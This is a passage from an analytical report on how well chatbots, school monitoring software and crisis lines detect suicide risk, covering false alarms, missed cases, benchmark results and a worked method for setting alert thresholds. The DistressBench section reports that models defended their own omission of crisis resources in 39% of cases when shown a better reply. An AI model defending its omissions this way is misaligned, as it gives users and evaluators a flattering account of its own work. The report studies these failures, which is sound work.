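OpenAI published the gains but not the scores before and after the update. If a 50% improvement means that the share of safe responses rose by half, that share was at most 67% before the update, so ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these difficult cases. Rises from 40% to 60% and from 60% to 90% would both be 50% improvements, but the first would leave four times as many unsafe responses as the second.

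The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. An average of 4.34 could mean that most notes had a trivial flaw, or that five in six were perfect and the rest were badly wrong. The difference matters because a wrong note can carry a false alarm into later conversations. If the model mistook a novelist's draft for a confession, the novelist might get guarded answers for as long as OpenAI keeps the note. OpenAI found that in everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes. That is reassuring about ordinary users, but people with a wrong note could be too few to affect the result.

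### Anthropic's banner and the missing error rates

*Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that Anthropic, too, would rather offer support that a user does not need than miss someone who could use it. This preference is easier to defend here than for parent alerts, because the user can dismiss the helpline banner and nobody else is notified. Once shown, the banner does not appear again for about two hours. This pause prevents some alert fatigue, but a user whose state worsens during it will not see a second banner, although Claude can still suggest a helpline in its replies.

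According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the banner's classifier is designed to flag users' own suicidal thoughts, fiction about suicide, and requests for advice on helping someone else. A banner shown to a worried parent is therefore correct by Anthropic's definition, but a false alarm if the target is the user's own risk. An error rate for this classifier would mean little unless it were reported with the definition used.

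Anthropic gives no such rate in the protocol or the help page. OpenAI's announcements of parent alerts and trusted contacts do not report what share of at-risk users the system flags, how many flags the reviewers reject, or how many notices are warranted. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026 (Chakarian, 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*). That month, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had received no alerts after explicitly discussing suicidal thoughts on new parent-linked accounts.

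OpenAI could publish its PPV, as judged by its reviewers, with little extra work, since they already rule on every flag that could lead to a notice. Sensitivity is much harder to measure. If 0.15% of users are at risk and the classifier catches 90% of them, about one in 6,700 unflagged users is a missed case. To find 30 missed cases in a random sample, staff would have to read the conversations of about 200,000 people, nearly all of whom had given no cause for concern. Sampling more heavily from scores just below the threshold would reduce that number, but staff would still be intruding on users' privacy.

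Companies can share real data without publishing it. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an outside evaluator, anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental-health support. Transluce used it to make its simulated conversations more realistic.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined real conversations with Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two are at universities. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their data.

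Ash has two safeguards. The chatbot is trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources such as a helpline. A separate two-stage classifier reads the user's messages. A fast model flags anything that might be relevant, and a slower language model checks those flags. If the slower model confirms a risk, a banner appears.

To look for misses, the researchers had another AI model, the judge, read each conversation four times. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

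| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Times the judge had to flag a conversation | At least 1 in 4 | At least 3 in 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Also flagged by the classifier, so not reviewed | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Found to contain a risk of suicide or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

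The classifier missed 80 conversations that contained a risk, and the chatbot, Ash, offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-injury, not suicide. In one, the only sign was an abbreviation in the user's last message. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm, again without giving a number, and the user later wrote that the urge had passed. Stamatis and colleagues reasonably consider these three edge cases, but by the same standard, any reply with a helpline number counts as a success, however poor the rest of it is.

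The reported end-to-end miss rate of 0.38% is 3 misses divided by the 800 conversations the judge flagged. This denominator is too large, because the psychologists found no risk in 264 of the conversations they reviewed. Even if all 456 unreviewed conversations contained a risk, the total with a risk would be 536, so the miss rate among them was at least 0.56%.

The paper does not report the classifier's own sensitivity, but the same figures allow a rough estimate. The classifier caught at most 456 of 536 cases (85%), and fewer if some of its flags were wrong. A service relying on it alone would have missed at least one in seven of the cases the judge found. This is the audit's most useful result for designing a triage system because it shows how much the second safeguard contributed.

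The audit cannot show how many cases the judge missed, because nobody reviewed the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag, or did not flag often enough. If 0.1% of those contained a risk and received no crisis response, there would be 22 misses instead of 3, and a miss rate of about 4%. Stamatis and colleagues call 0.38% a lower bound for this reason. But elsewhere they give a false-negative rate of "0/20,000" for suicide risk, which treats the unreviewed conversations as if they had been checked and contained no misses. This is a form of verification bias. A psychologist who read a random 3,000 of the 19,200 and found no misses could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.1% of the 19,200 were misses.

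The judge, the chatbot and the classifier's second stage are all language models, so they may miss the same oblique remarks, and a case that all three missed would never reach a psychologist. They do not always fail together, though. The chatbot correctly interpreted one user's private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts when the classifier did not.

The December result may look better than it is because the review rule changed between the two batches. All three failures came from September, when one flag out of four was enough for review. In December, conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice went unread, and these are probably the ambiguous ones where failures are most likely.

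The psychologists' labels seem reliable. The first two reviewers agreed on 97% of cases, which implies a kappa of about 0.9, far above most of the kappas for clinicians who rate replies or risk levels. The reviewers only had to decide whether a conversation contained a risk and whether Ash had offered crisis resources, which is easier than grading severity.

Stamatis and colleagues did not measure false alarms, which they argue do much less harm in a chatbot than in a clinic. That is true when the chatbot only shows a banner, but it would not be true if another company used a similar classifier to alert parents. False alarms would also make up a larger share of alerts in a general-purpose chatbot, where fewer conversations contain a risk. If 2.7% of conversations contain a risk, the most these figures allow for the cases the judge found, a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 99% specificity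 has a PPV of 70%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, its PPV falls to 11%.

### What schools do with their alerts

The best public figures on false alarms in schools come from Lawrence, Kansas, which used Gaggle's monitoring software. Lurye (2025) obtained the district's data through a public records request for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused over 200 of these false alarms. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

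The software's PPV can't be fairly compared with that of hospital models that predict suicide deaths, though it would be far higher than any of theirs if about a third of alerts were worth having. The software also looks for violence, bullying and nudity, and an alert counted as real if school staff thought it was a genuine issue of any kind. Officials say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence; if there were 60, they would make up 5% of the alerts.

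Gaggle says trained staff remove false positives before schools see them, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. If this is right, the false alarms had also passed a human check, although students suing the Lawrence district allege that Gaggle outsources the work. The alerts initially overwhelmed undertrained school staff, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district*. The district later changed the settings to reduce false alerts. Nobody has published how this affected the number of pupils the system missed, and schools rarely have any way to know.

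Vendors hold most of the relevant data. In a 2024 email published in MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, the sender declined to answer a set of questions in full because of intellectual property concerns, and instead offered publicly available evidence, including a survey of educators. Such a survey can show whether staff like the product, but not whether pupils are safer. The Lawrence figures also describe software the district no longer uses. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product that needs its own count of false alarms.

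A school alert can have much more serious consequences than a banner. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, and Lurye reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. That is about one for every seven alerts. The figures do not show how many of the 72 pupils were in danger, so they cannot be used to calculate a PPV or count false alarms. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examinations as traumatic and damaging.

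These cases should change the threshold even if they are a small minority. Suppose that most false alarms lead to a short talk with a counsellor, that one in 50 leads to an involuntary examination, and that the examination is 100 times as bad for the pupil as the talk. The average false alarm is then about three times as bad as the talk alone, so a low threshold should roughly triple. A school that could ensure no pupil was involuntarily examined without an independent clinical assessment could reasonably set a lower threshold and find more pupils who need help.

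Some of the harm comes from alerts about things other than suicide risk. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. She spent the night in a cell, and her parents' lawsuit says she was interrogated and strip-searched. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the product as intended. Collecting the data also puts students' privacy at risk. In Washington state, reporters who made a records request received almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, unredacted and stored without a password, according to The Independent. This risk is a reason against monitoring at any alert threshold, because the software has to process a pupil's work before it can flag anything.

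Teachers and officials say the software has saved lives. Their individual accounts are credible, since a counsellor who learns that a pupil is suicidal can help, but they do not show what would have happened without the software. A friend, parent or teacher might have noticed some of the same pupils, and others might have written more openly if nobody had been watching.

### Errors in a crisis-line queue

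When a crisis line ranks its queue, the main harm from an error is delay, and any minutes the ranking saves for one person are added to the waits of others. Suppose 20 people are waiting, two of them in immediate danger, and a counsellor becomes free every minute. If counsellors answer in order of arrival, each person can expect to wait 10.5 minutes on average. If a perfect model puts the two at the front, they wait 1.5 minutes on average and the other 18 wait 11.5, only one minute longer than before.

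A false alarm in this queue makes other people wait about a minute longer each, which justifies a very low threshold for priority. But if the model gives priority to nearly everyone, the queue is back in order of arrival and the benefit is lost. A miss can make someone in danger wait longer than they would with no model. If the model ranks one of the two people in danger last, that person waits 20 minutes, and longer if new arrivals keep going ahead of them. A limit on how long anyone can wait, whatever their score, would limit this delay.

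Crisis Text Line's model learns from counsellors' ratings, but someone who gives up waiting is never rated. If people in danger are more likely to give up when the model ranks them low, the data the charity would use to find the model's worst misses will not include them.

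## What scripted tests of chatbots find

In scripted tests, testers (or language models playing users) send a chatbot prepared messages that contain signs of risk. The testers know which messages should produce an alert or a referral, so they can count every miss, whereas live services rarely find their own.

The designers also decide what share of the messages contain a risk, so the test can't measure PPV in ordinary use. It can't measure false alarms either unless it includes harmless messages, and confirming that the false-alarm rate is low takes many of them. If a filter correctly cleared all 900 harmless messages in a test, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 300. At a prevalence of 0.15%, that rate would produce about two false alarms for every true case.

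### Parent alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features for users aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media, a US advocacy group for children, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August on paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds with a linked parent and others to 17-year-olds without one (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The second round began on 25 August and used the same prompts and kinds of account.

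The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived. Some of these conversations lasted up to an hour, according to the testers' own report, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). The testers received four alerts on other accounts, all of which had weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports only two alerts, presumably because it covers only part of the testing.

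A conversation contains many prompts and needs only one alert, so two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean that ChatGPT caught 0.4% of cases. The new accounts are easier to interpret. If each had even a one-in-five chance of producing an alert, 13 accounts would produce no alerts only about 5% of the time.

That calculation assumes the alerts were switched on. OpenAI disputed the findings and, after the tests, disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account. If so, some tests on new accounts may have failed for a reason unrelated to the classifier or its threshold. Fowler replies that the testers also saw failures well beyond that window and that the disclosure does not change their conclusion. The strength of this reply depends on how many accounts were past the window. The delay is itself a safety problem, since some parents will link an account because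 they are worried that day.

Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than the severity of what a teenager says. Four alerts are too few to establish this, and the older accounts had more chances to trigger one because they had held more conversations. If every serious conversation had a 2% chance of triggering an alert, 200 conversations on old accounts would produce about four alerts, and 13 on new accounts would usually produce none. If OpenAI requires a history, the rule would reduce false alarms from single odd remarks, but it would also give new users a higher threshold and miss many first disclosures. The test also cannot show whether the classifier or OpenAI's human reviewers caused the misses.

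After the launch, ChatGPT also missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted. Among prompts that clinical reviewers had marked as needing a crisis resource, it named a hotline in 23% of responses, down from 33% before the launch, and referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional in 58%, down from 68%. It more often suggested talking to a trusted adult. The "one in four" figure must count more than hotlines as referrals, because about three in four of these responses named no hotline. Teen mode may not have caused the fall in hotline referrals, since OpenAI may have changed other parts of ChatGPT in the same weeks.

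Some teenagers don't get these protections because ChatGPT treats them as adults, so the threshold for parent alerts doesn't affect them. OpenAI says it can estimate a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. The testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, with hints such as middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to Teen mode, even after the testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

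### ChatGPT Health and its crisis banner

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service on 9–11 January 2026, days after its launch. The researchers wrote short cases and asked the service to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Three physicians classified each case independently, then agreed on the right answer. They used guidelines from 56 medical societies, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The main test had 30 scenarios, each written with and without test results and vital signs. The researchers made 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which produced 960 responses.

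The widely reported result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, or 33 of 64 responses. All 64 came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service made no such error in 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis. Across all the cases with a single right answer, it overstated urgency in 119 of 480 responses and understated it in 43. In the psychiatric cases among them, it overstated urgency in 11 of 64 responses and understated it in one.

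*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) attributes the failures to the original test's format, which made the model choose a letter and forbade clarifying questions. In the paper's own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, but two Claude models were right every time in both formats. This is good evidence that a forced choice can create apparent misses, but weaker evidence that it explains the original result. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, and GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department all 32 times when given the original prompts, including the lettered options. ChatGPT Health seems to have run on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, which may explain part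 of the difference.

ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing users to the US crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues drew their findings about suicide risk from whether the banner appeared in seven scenarios that all involved suicidal thoughts. This measure does not depend on the letters.

| Scenario | Person had identified a method | Physicians' answer | Banner shown, with test results | Banner shown, without |
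|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation with an identified method | Yes | 24–48 hours or emergency | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Yes | 24–48 hours or emergency | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First ideation, under acute stress | Yes | 24–48 hours | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ideation after losing a job | No | 24–48 hours | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ideation after antidepressants failed | No | 24–48 hours | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
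| Ideation linked to alcohol | No | 24–48 hours or emergency | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Passive ideation in worsening depression | No | 24–48 hours | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. If it belonged in all of them, its sensitivity was 18%. The banner seems to have had almost no relation to risk. It appeared in 17% of responses when the person had identified a method and in 20% when they had not, and 23 of the 25 banners in the lower-risk group came from one scenario. The table therefore doesn't really support what Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told Mount Sinai, that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The 16 variants of a case nearly always gave the same result, so the test in effect has 14 cases, and the banner appeared at least once in four of them.

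In the first case, the most revealing, adding test results and vital signs switched the banner off in all 16 variants. The prompts with results opened with a question about what "these results might mean", so the system may have treated them as questions about a blood test. Setting a threshold is hard when information irrelevant to the danger changes the score this much. None of the seven scenarios was harmless, so the table does not show how often the banner would appear to people who did not need it.

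### Recognising a crisis without acting fully on it

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, separately measured whether models recognise a crisis and whether they act on it. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide or self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician revised and extended an AI-drafted checklist of what a good reply should do, with a weight for each item. Three AI judges marked replies from 25 models. The best model satisfied 88.4% of the weighted items and the median model 71.4%. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but those clinicians could see the checklist.

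The checklist has items for recognising the crisis and others for resources, such as naming a particular crisis service or suggesting a safety step. Models satisfied every recognition item in 36,337 conversations, but missed at least one resource item in 12,824 of these (35.3%). Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed resource item and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. Applying the remaining 5.5% to the 35.3% suggests that models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations where they had recognised the crisis. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that chatbots spot distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources, which is too strong if "refer" means offering any route to help.

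The scoring rule adds to the failures because the judges marked only the last reply. In 21% of the longer conversations among the 200, the chatbot had offered a route to help earlier but did not repeat it. The case for this rule is that the last reply is the one in front of a user in crisis, though a user who already has the number arguably doesn't need it again. The clinicians marked by the same rule.

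These are failures of action because the measure includes only conversations in which the model fully recognised the crisis. Fixing them requires changing what happens after detection, for instance by having software attach a local helpline automatically instead of leaving it to the model. Lowering a detection threshold would not help. Some chatbot apps already show helplines in banners, but DistressBench tested the models without the apps, so an app user might have seen a helpline that the benchmark counted as missing.

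Training a model to include these items may be harder than it sounds. In a further experiment, Rein and colleagues showed models their own reply alongside one that satisfied an item they had missed. The models usually identified the reply that satisfied the item when they were given its wording, but usually chose their own when they were not. When the missing item was a resource, their responses defended the omission in 39% of cases. These defenses may sometimes have been right, since a long list of services can overwhelm someone in distress, but the experiment could not determine whether they were.

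Detection failures were common too. The resource measure applies to 713 of the conversations, and 25 models answered each one three times, for a total of about 53,500 responses. Only about two-thirds of these responses satisfied every recognition item. Some of the apparent failures in the other third may reflect labelling problems. Clinicians agreed with one another less about recognition (75%) than about anything else on the checklist, partly because they differed on whether a reply must name the distress or can simply respond to it.

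One company's filter seems to have wrongly targeted agitation rather than suicide risk. The company's model returned an empty reply in 34.2% of conversations in which the user became increasingly agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would have scored all of these empty replies as successes.

All 718 conversations involve a real risk, so treating everyone as suicidal doesn't lower a model's score. Long replies also have an advantage because they can cover more items. Muse Spark 1.2, which ranked first, wrote a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model. A simple adjustment for length moved it to seventh.

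### A detection test with harmless messages

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in a filter from the health-technology company Verily. The filter checks each message separately for a mental-health crisis, a category that includes suicide risk, self-harm, psychosis, abuse and several other dangers. They tested it on 1,800 messages written by language models, half of them harmless, and on 794 human-written messages from a public dataset.

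| | Messages written by AI | Messages written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 99.0% | 98.2% |
| Specificity | 99.2% | 85.9% |
| Misses | 9 of 900 | 7 |
| False alarms | 7 of 900 | 56 |
| Projected PPV if 2% of messages show a crisis | 72% | 12% |
| Projected PPV if 0.5% do | 38% | 3% |

The AI-written messages were easy to classify. About 91% of those in the crisis half stated the danger outright, and the harmless half was about topics such as appointments, insurance and laboratory results. Two clinicians agreed on the labels with a kappa of 0.99, far higher than clinicians usually reach on suicide risk, probably because hardly any messages were borderline. Only about 80 crisis messages were ambiguous, and if all nine of the filter's misses were among them, its sensitivity for ambiguous messages would be 89%.

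On messages written by people, the filter's sensitivity hardly changed, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14%. A service that had chosen its response based on the first test would have badly underestimated its workload. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, as OpenAI estimates, the filter's PPV would be about 6% based on the first test and 0.3% based on the second. Its real PPV would be somewhat higher because it also looks for other crises. Nelson and colleagues conclude that people should check its alerts.

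They also report that the Verily filter beat a general moderation model from OpenAI, which caught 42% of the AI-written crisis messages. But OpenAI's model raised only one false alarm in 900, and its projected PPV at 0.5% prevalence was 68%, compared with 38% for the Verily filter. The two systems were set at different trade-offs between misses and false alarms, so comparing their sensitivity at the same specificity would have been more informative. OpenAI's model was also not built to find some of the crises in the test, such as neglect. Eight of the nine authors work for Verily and own shares in it.

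### Why the tests disagree

| Test | Who set the right answer | Harmless cases | Systems tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media | Testers, with clinical reviewers | Homework and other everyday topics, tested for other purposes | ChatGPT app, July–September 2026 |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Three physicians, using guidelines | Some physical complaints, but none of the suicide scenarios | ChatGPT Health, January 2026 |
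| Rein and colleagues | The clinician who wrote each conversation | None | 25 models, 2026 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Two clinicians per message, all among the authors | Half of all messages | Verily's filter and two general moderation models, 2025 |

Designers of scripted tests choose their own threshold for when a chatbot should raise an alert. OpenAI promises to notify parents only in "limited high-risk situations", so a conversation that Common Sense Media counts as a missed alert may be one that OpenAI had decided not to report. This probably doesn't explain most of the misses, because the test included explicit statements. But when messages are vaguer, a test can't show whether the classifier missed the risk or detected it at a level below the company's threshold. Companies could resolve this by publishing examples of conversations just above and just below their thresholds.

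Results also depend on the model and how testers access it. In the largest recent test, published in August 2026, Transluce used 157 simulated users to hold more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of AI systems released since May 2024. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than GPT-4o and other models from that period did. Findings about those older models are therefore a poor guide to current ones. Transluce also found that, apart from their banners, consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models accessed through the developers' interface. The unreliable banner in ChatGPT Health is therefore more worrying if other apps depend on similar ones.

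The remaining failures tend to occur when the danger is implicit and the user asks for help with a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and occasionally with a farewell note. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026). The company mpathic tested models with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians and also found that they handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Unlike most of the resource failures in DistressBench, these are failures of detection. A more sensitive system might catch some of them, but it would also interrupt more people who are writing fiction.

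Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots responded appropriately to clear, brief prompts but did much worse in long conversations. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on conversations of three to five user messages, although the longer conversations may have involved harder cases. Its scripts fix the user's messages in advance, so they stay the same even when a good reply should reassure the user or a bad one should anger them. Simulated users can react, but they may express distress more clearly than people who are hiding it.

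These tests still include few harmless messages that are hard to tell apart from a crisis. A useful set would include dark jokes, song lyrics, crime fiction, grief and questions from people worried about a friend, which a live classifier is likely to misread. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced a benchmark, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as emergencies. The benchmark grades replies, but researchers could run a crisis classifier over its conversations and count how often the classifier flags ordinary distress as a crisis.

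## How to set thresholds, step by step

This example uses an invented chatbot service with 1 million weekly users, of whom 1,500 are at risk of suicide in any given week. That rate, 0.15%, is borrowed from OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT. A classifier gives every user a calibrated score. The team that runs it has already written down what "at risk" means and now has to decide at what scores to act.

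### A threshold for each action

The service can show crisis resources, ask a staff member to read the conversation, or contact a third party such as a parent. Showing crisis resources unnecessarily does far less harm than calling a parent unnecessarily, so the team decides for each action how many false alarms it would accept to reach one more person at risk. The threshold formula converts each number into a threshold score.

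| Action | False alarms accepted per true case | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Show crisis resources | 400 | 0.25% |
| Human review | 49 | 2% |
| Contact a third party | 4 | 20% |

Suppose that at the lowest threshold the classifier flags 98% of people at risk and 3% of everyone else. About 31,400 users a week would see crisis resources, and 30 people at risk would not.

Another team could defend different ratios, but it should base them on what the service actually does after a flag. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on "warm handoffs", in which a provider connects a patient directly to the next source of care. These worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. If reviewers could introduce a user to a counsellor during the chat, a correct flag would do more good and the review threshold could be lower. Saltz and Leibowicz also heard that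 emergency intervention is especially fraught for minorities at higher risk of police violence. A service that calls the police needs a higher threshold than one that emails a friend the user has nominated, and 20% may be too low for calling the police.

The 20% threshold applies to the person's risk after the review. If reviewers confirm 80% of true cases and 5% of false alarms, a confirmation multiplies the odds by 16. A person scored at 2% then has a risk of 25%, and the service should make contact. A person scored at 1% reaches only 14%, which is below the threshold, so reviewing people at that score is worth the staff time only if reviewers can offer a milder response than contact.

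### Two settings for human review

Suppose the team is choosing between two settings for human review. Each review takes ten minutes, and a full-time reviewer works 40 hours a week.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99.9% |
| People at risk flagged | 1,350 | 900 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Total flagged | 11,335 | about 1,900 |
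| People at risk missed | 150 | 600 |
| PPV | 12% | 47% |
| Full-time reviewers | 47 | 8 |

The choice between the two settings depends on the roughly 9,440 people whom only the looser setting flags. Of these, 450 (4.8%) are at risk, which means about 20 false alarms for each true case. This team accepts up to 49, so it should choose the looser setting. A team that accepted fewer than 20 should choose the stricter one. The looser setting's overall PPV of 12% is also far above the 2% threshold, but it shouldn't decide the choice because it counts the 900 at-risk people whom the stricter setting would also find.

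Finding each of those 450 people takes about three and a half hours of reviewers' time, compared with 21 minutes for each person the stricter setting finds. Reviewers must also cover all 168 hours of the week, so a team of 47 has about 11 on duty at any moment, and the stricter setting's team of 8 has two. One absence from the smaller team halves the capacity of a shift.

At a November 2025 meeting on AI therapy devices, an adviser to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked how to stop companies from meeting a "human in the loop" requirement with too few people. The head of a company that uses licensed counsellors replied that regulations must require enough professionals for the volume of users (minutes in FDA, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, 2025). A regulator could calculate how many are needed from the number of flags per week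 and the time each review takes.

### Combining several raters' labels

A real team must estimate sensitivity and specificity from labelled conversations, and its raters will disagree about some of them. Suppose three clinicians label every conversation in a test set where 1% of people are at risk. Each clinician recognises 80% of the people at risk and clears 97% of the others, and their errors are independent. The team has to choose how many "yes" votes make a positive label.

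| Rule for a positive label | Share of true cases labelled positive | Share of positive labels that are right | Measured sensitivity of a filter with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater says yes | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| At least two say yes | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| All three say yes | 51% | 99.5% | 90% |

The first rule misses a true case only if all three raters miss it, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But one rater's mistake is enough to give a positive label to someone who is not at risk, so 8.7% of these people (1 − 0.97³) get one.

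The rule for combining raters' votes is itself a threshold. With these raters, a person with one yes vote out of three has a 1.1% chance of being at risk, hardly more than average. The chance is 60% with two yes votes and 99.5% with three. "Any rater says yes" therefore counts a person with about a 1% risk as positive, while a majority vote requires a risk of at least 60%. These probabilities also depend on prevalence. At the live service's prevalence of 0.15%, two yes votes mean a risk of only 18%, which is enough for a review but just short of the threshold for contacting a third party.

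The filter is the same in every row, but a company could report its sensitivity as 10%, 70% or 90% (last column) without falsifying anything. The unanimous rule gives the most accurate figure here, but only because the example assumes that the filter finds subtle cases as easily as obvious ones. In practice, the cases on which all three clinicians agree are probably easier for the filter too, so the measured sensitivity would be too high.

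If the raters all made the same mistakes, the three rules would give identical labels. Each rule would find 80% of true cases, and 21% of its positives would be correct. Adding raters helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. A sensible compromise is to look more closely at every conversation with at least one yes vote, and to settle its label only after the raters have discussed it or learned more about the person.

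### Repeating the analysis for each rater

The choice between the two settings depends only on the people they treat differently, so the team can concentrate its labelling on those people. Suppose the three clinicians each read 1,000 conversations, drawn at random from the 9,440 that only the looser setting flags. This takes each of them about four weeks. The strictest clinician judges 4% of the users to be at risk, the second 6% and the third 10%.

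The looser setting is better whenever this share is above the review threshold. It is better under every rater's labels if the threshold is below 4%, and worse under all of them if the threshold is above 10%. Between 4% and 10%, the better setting depends on which rater's labels are used.

The team then repeats the comparison for every cost ratio it considers reasonable. If its members would accept between 30 and 100 false alarms per true case, the threshold lies between 1% and 3.2%, and the looser setting passes with every combination of ratio and labels. If one member would accept only 15, the threshold rises to 6.25%, and the looser setting fails under two of the three raters' labels. In that case, the team has to choose a definition and a ratio.

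A setting can pass this test and still be wrong if the clinicians all tend to see risk where there is none. To check for this, the team can mix in conversations with very low scores without telling the clinicians which ones they are. If the strictest clinician says yes to 1% of these, roughly a quarter of the 4% may be false, which leaves about 3%. That is still above 2%, though false labels may be more common among conversations that the classifier scores higher. Chance also matters, since a result of 4% in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a true share of 3% to 5%.

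### Auditing people the system did not flag

The simplest way to look for misses is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. If a sample of *n* conversations contains no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, or 0.015% for a sample of 20,000. The looser setting leaves 988,665 users unflagged, so there could still be as many as about 150 misses a week even if the audit finds none, assuming one conversation per user.

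The looser setting is expected to miss exactly that many people. The audit would be good evidence that the setting's sensitivity is at least 90%, but no evidence that it is higher. At one minute per conversation, the audit would take eight full-time staff one week. A smaller team could read 1,000 conversations a week for 20 weeks, but would have to start again whenever the company changed the classifier.

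Sampling some scores more heavily makes the audit more informative. In the example, about 20,100 users a week see crisis resources but score below the review threshold, and 120 of them are at risk. If staff read 2,000 of these users' conversations, they should find about 12 misses, each representing about ten in the whole group. The team can then estimate how many more at-risk users a lower review threshold would catch. If staff read another 18,000 conversations from the remaining 969,000 users, they will usually find no misses, but there could still be about 160 in that group. Those misses are the most worrying, because a slightly lower threshold would not catch them.

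A single clinician auditing 20,000 conversations with 97% specificity would wrongly mark about 600 as misses, though the sample probably contains only about three real ones. Requiring all three clinicians to agree would reduce the false findings to fewer than one on average. This adds little work, since the second clinician reads only the conversations the first marked, and the third reads only those the second confirmed. But the three would agree on only half of the real misses, so an audit that found none would be consistent with up to about 290 misses a week instead of 150.

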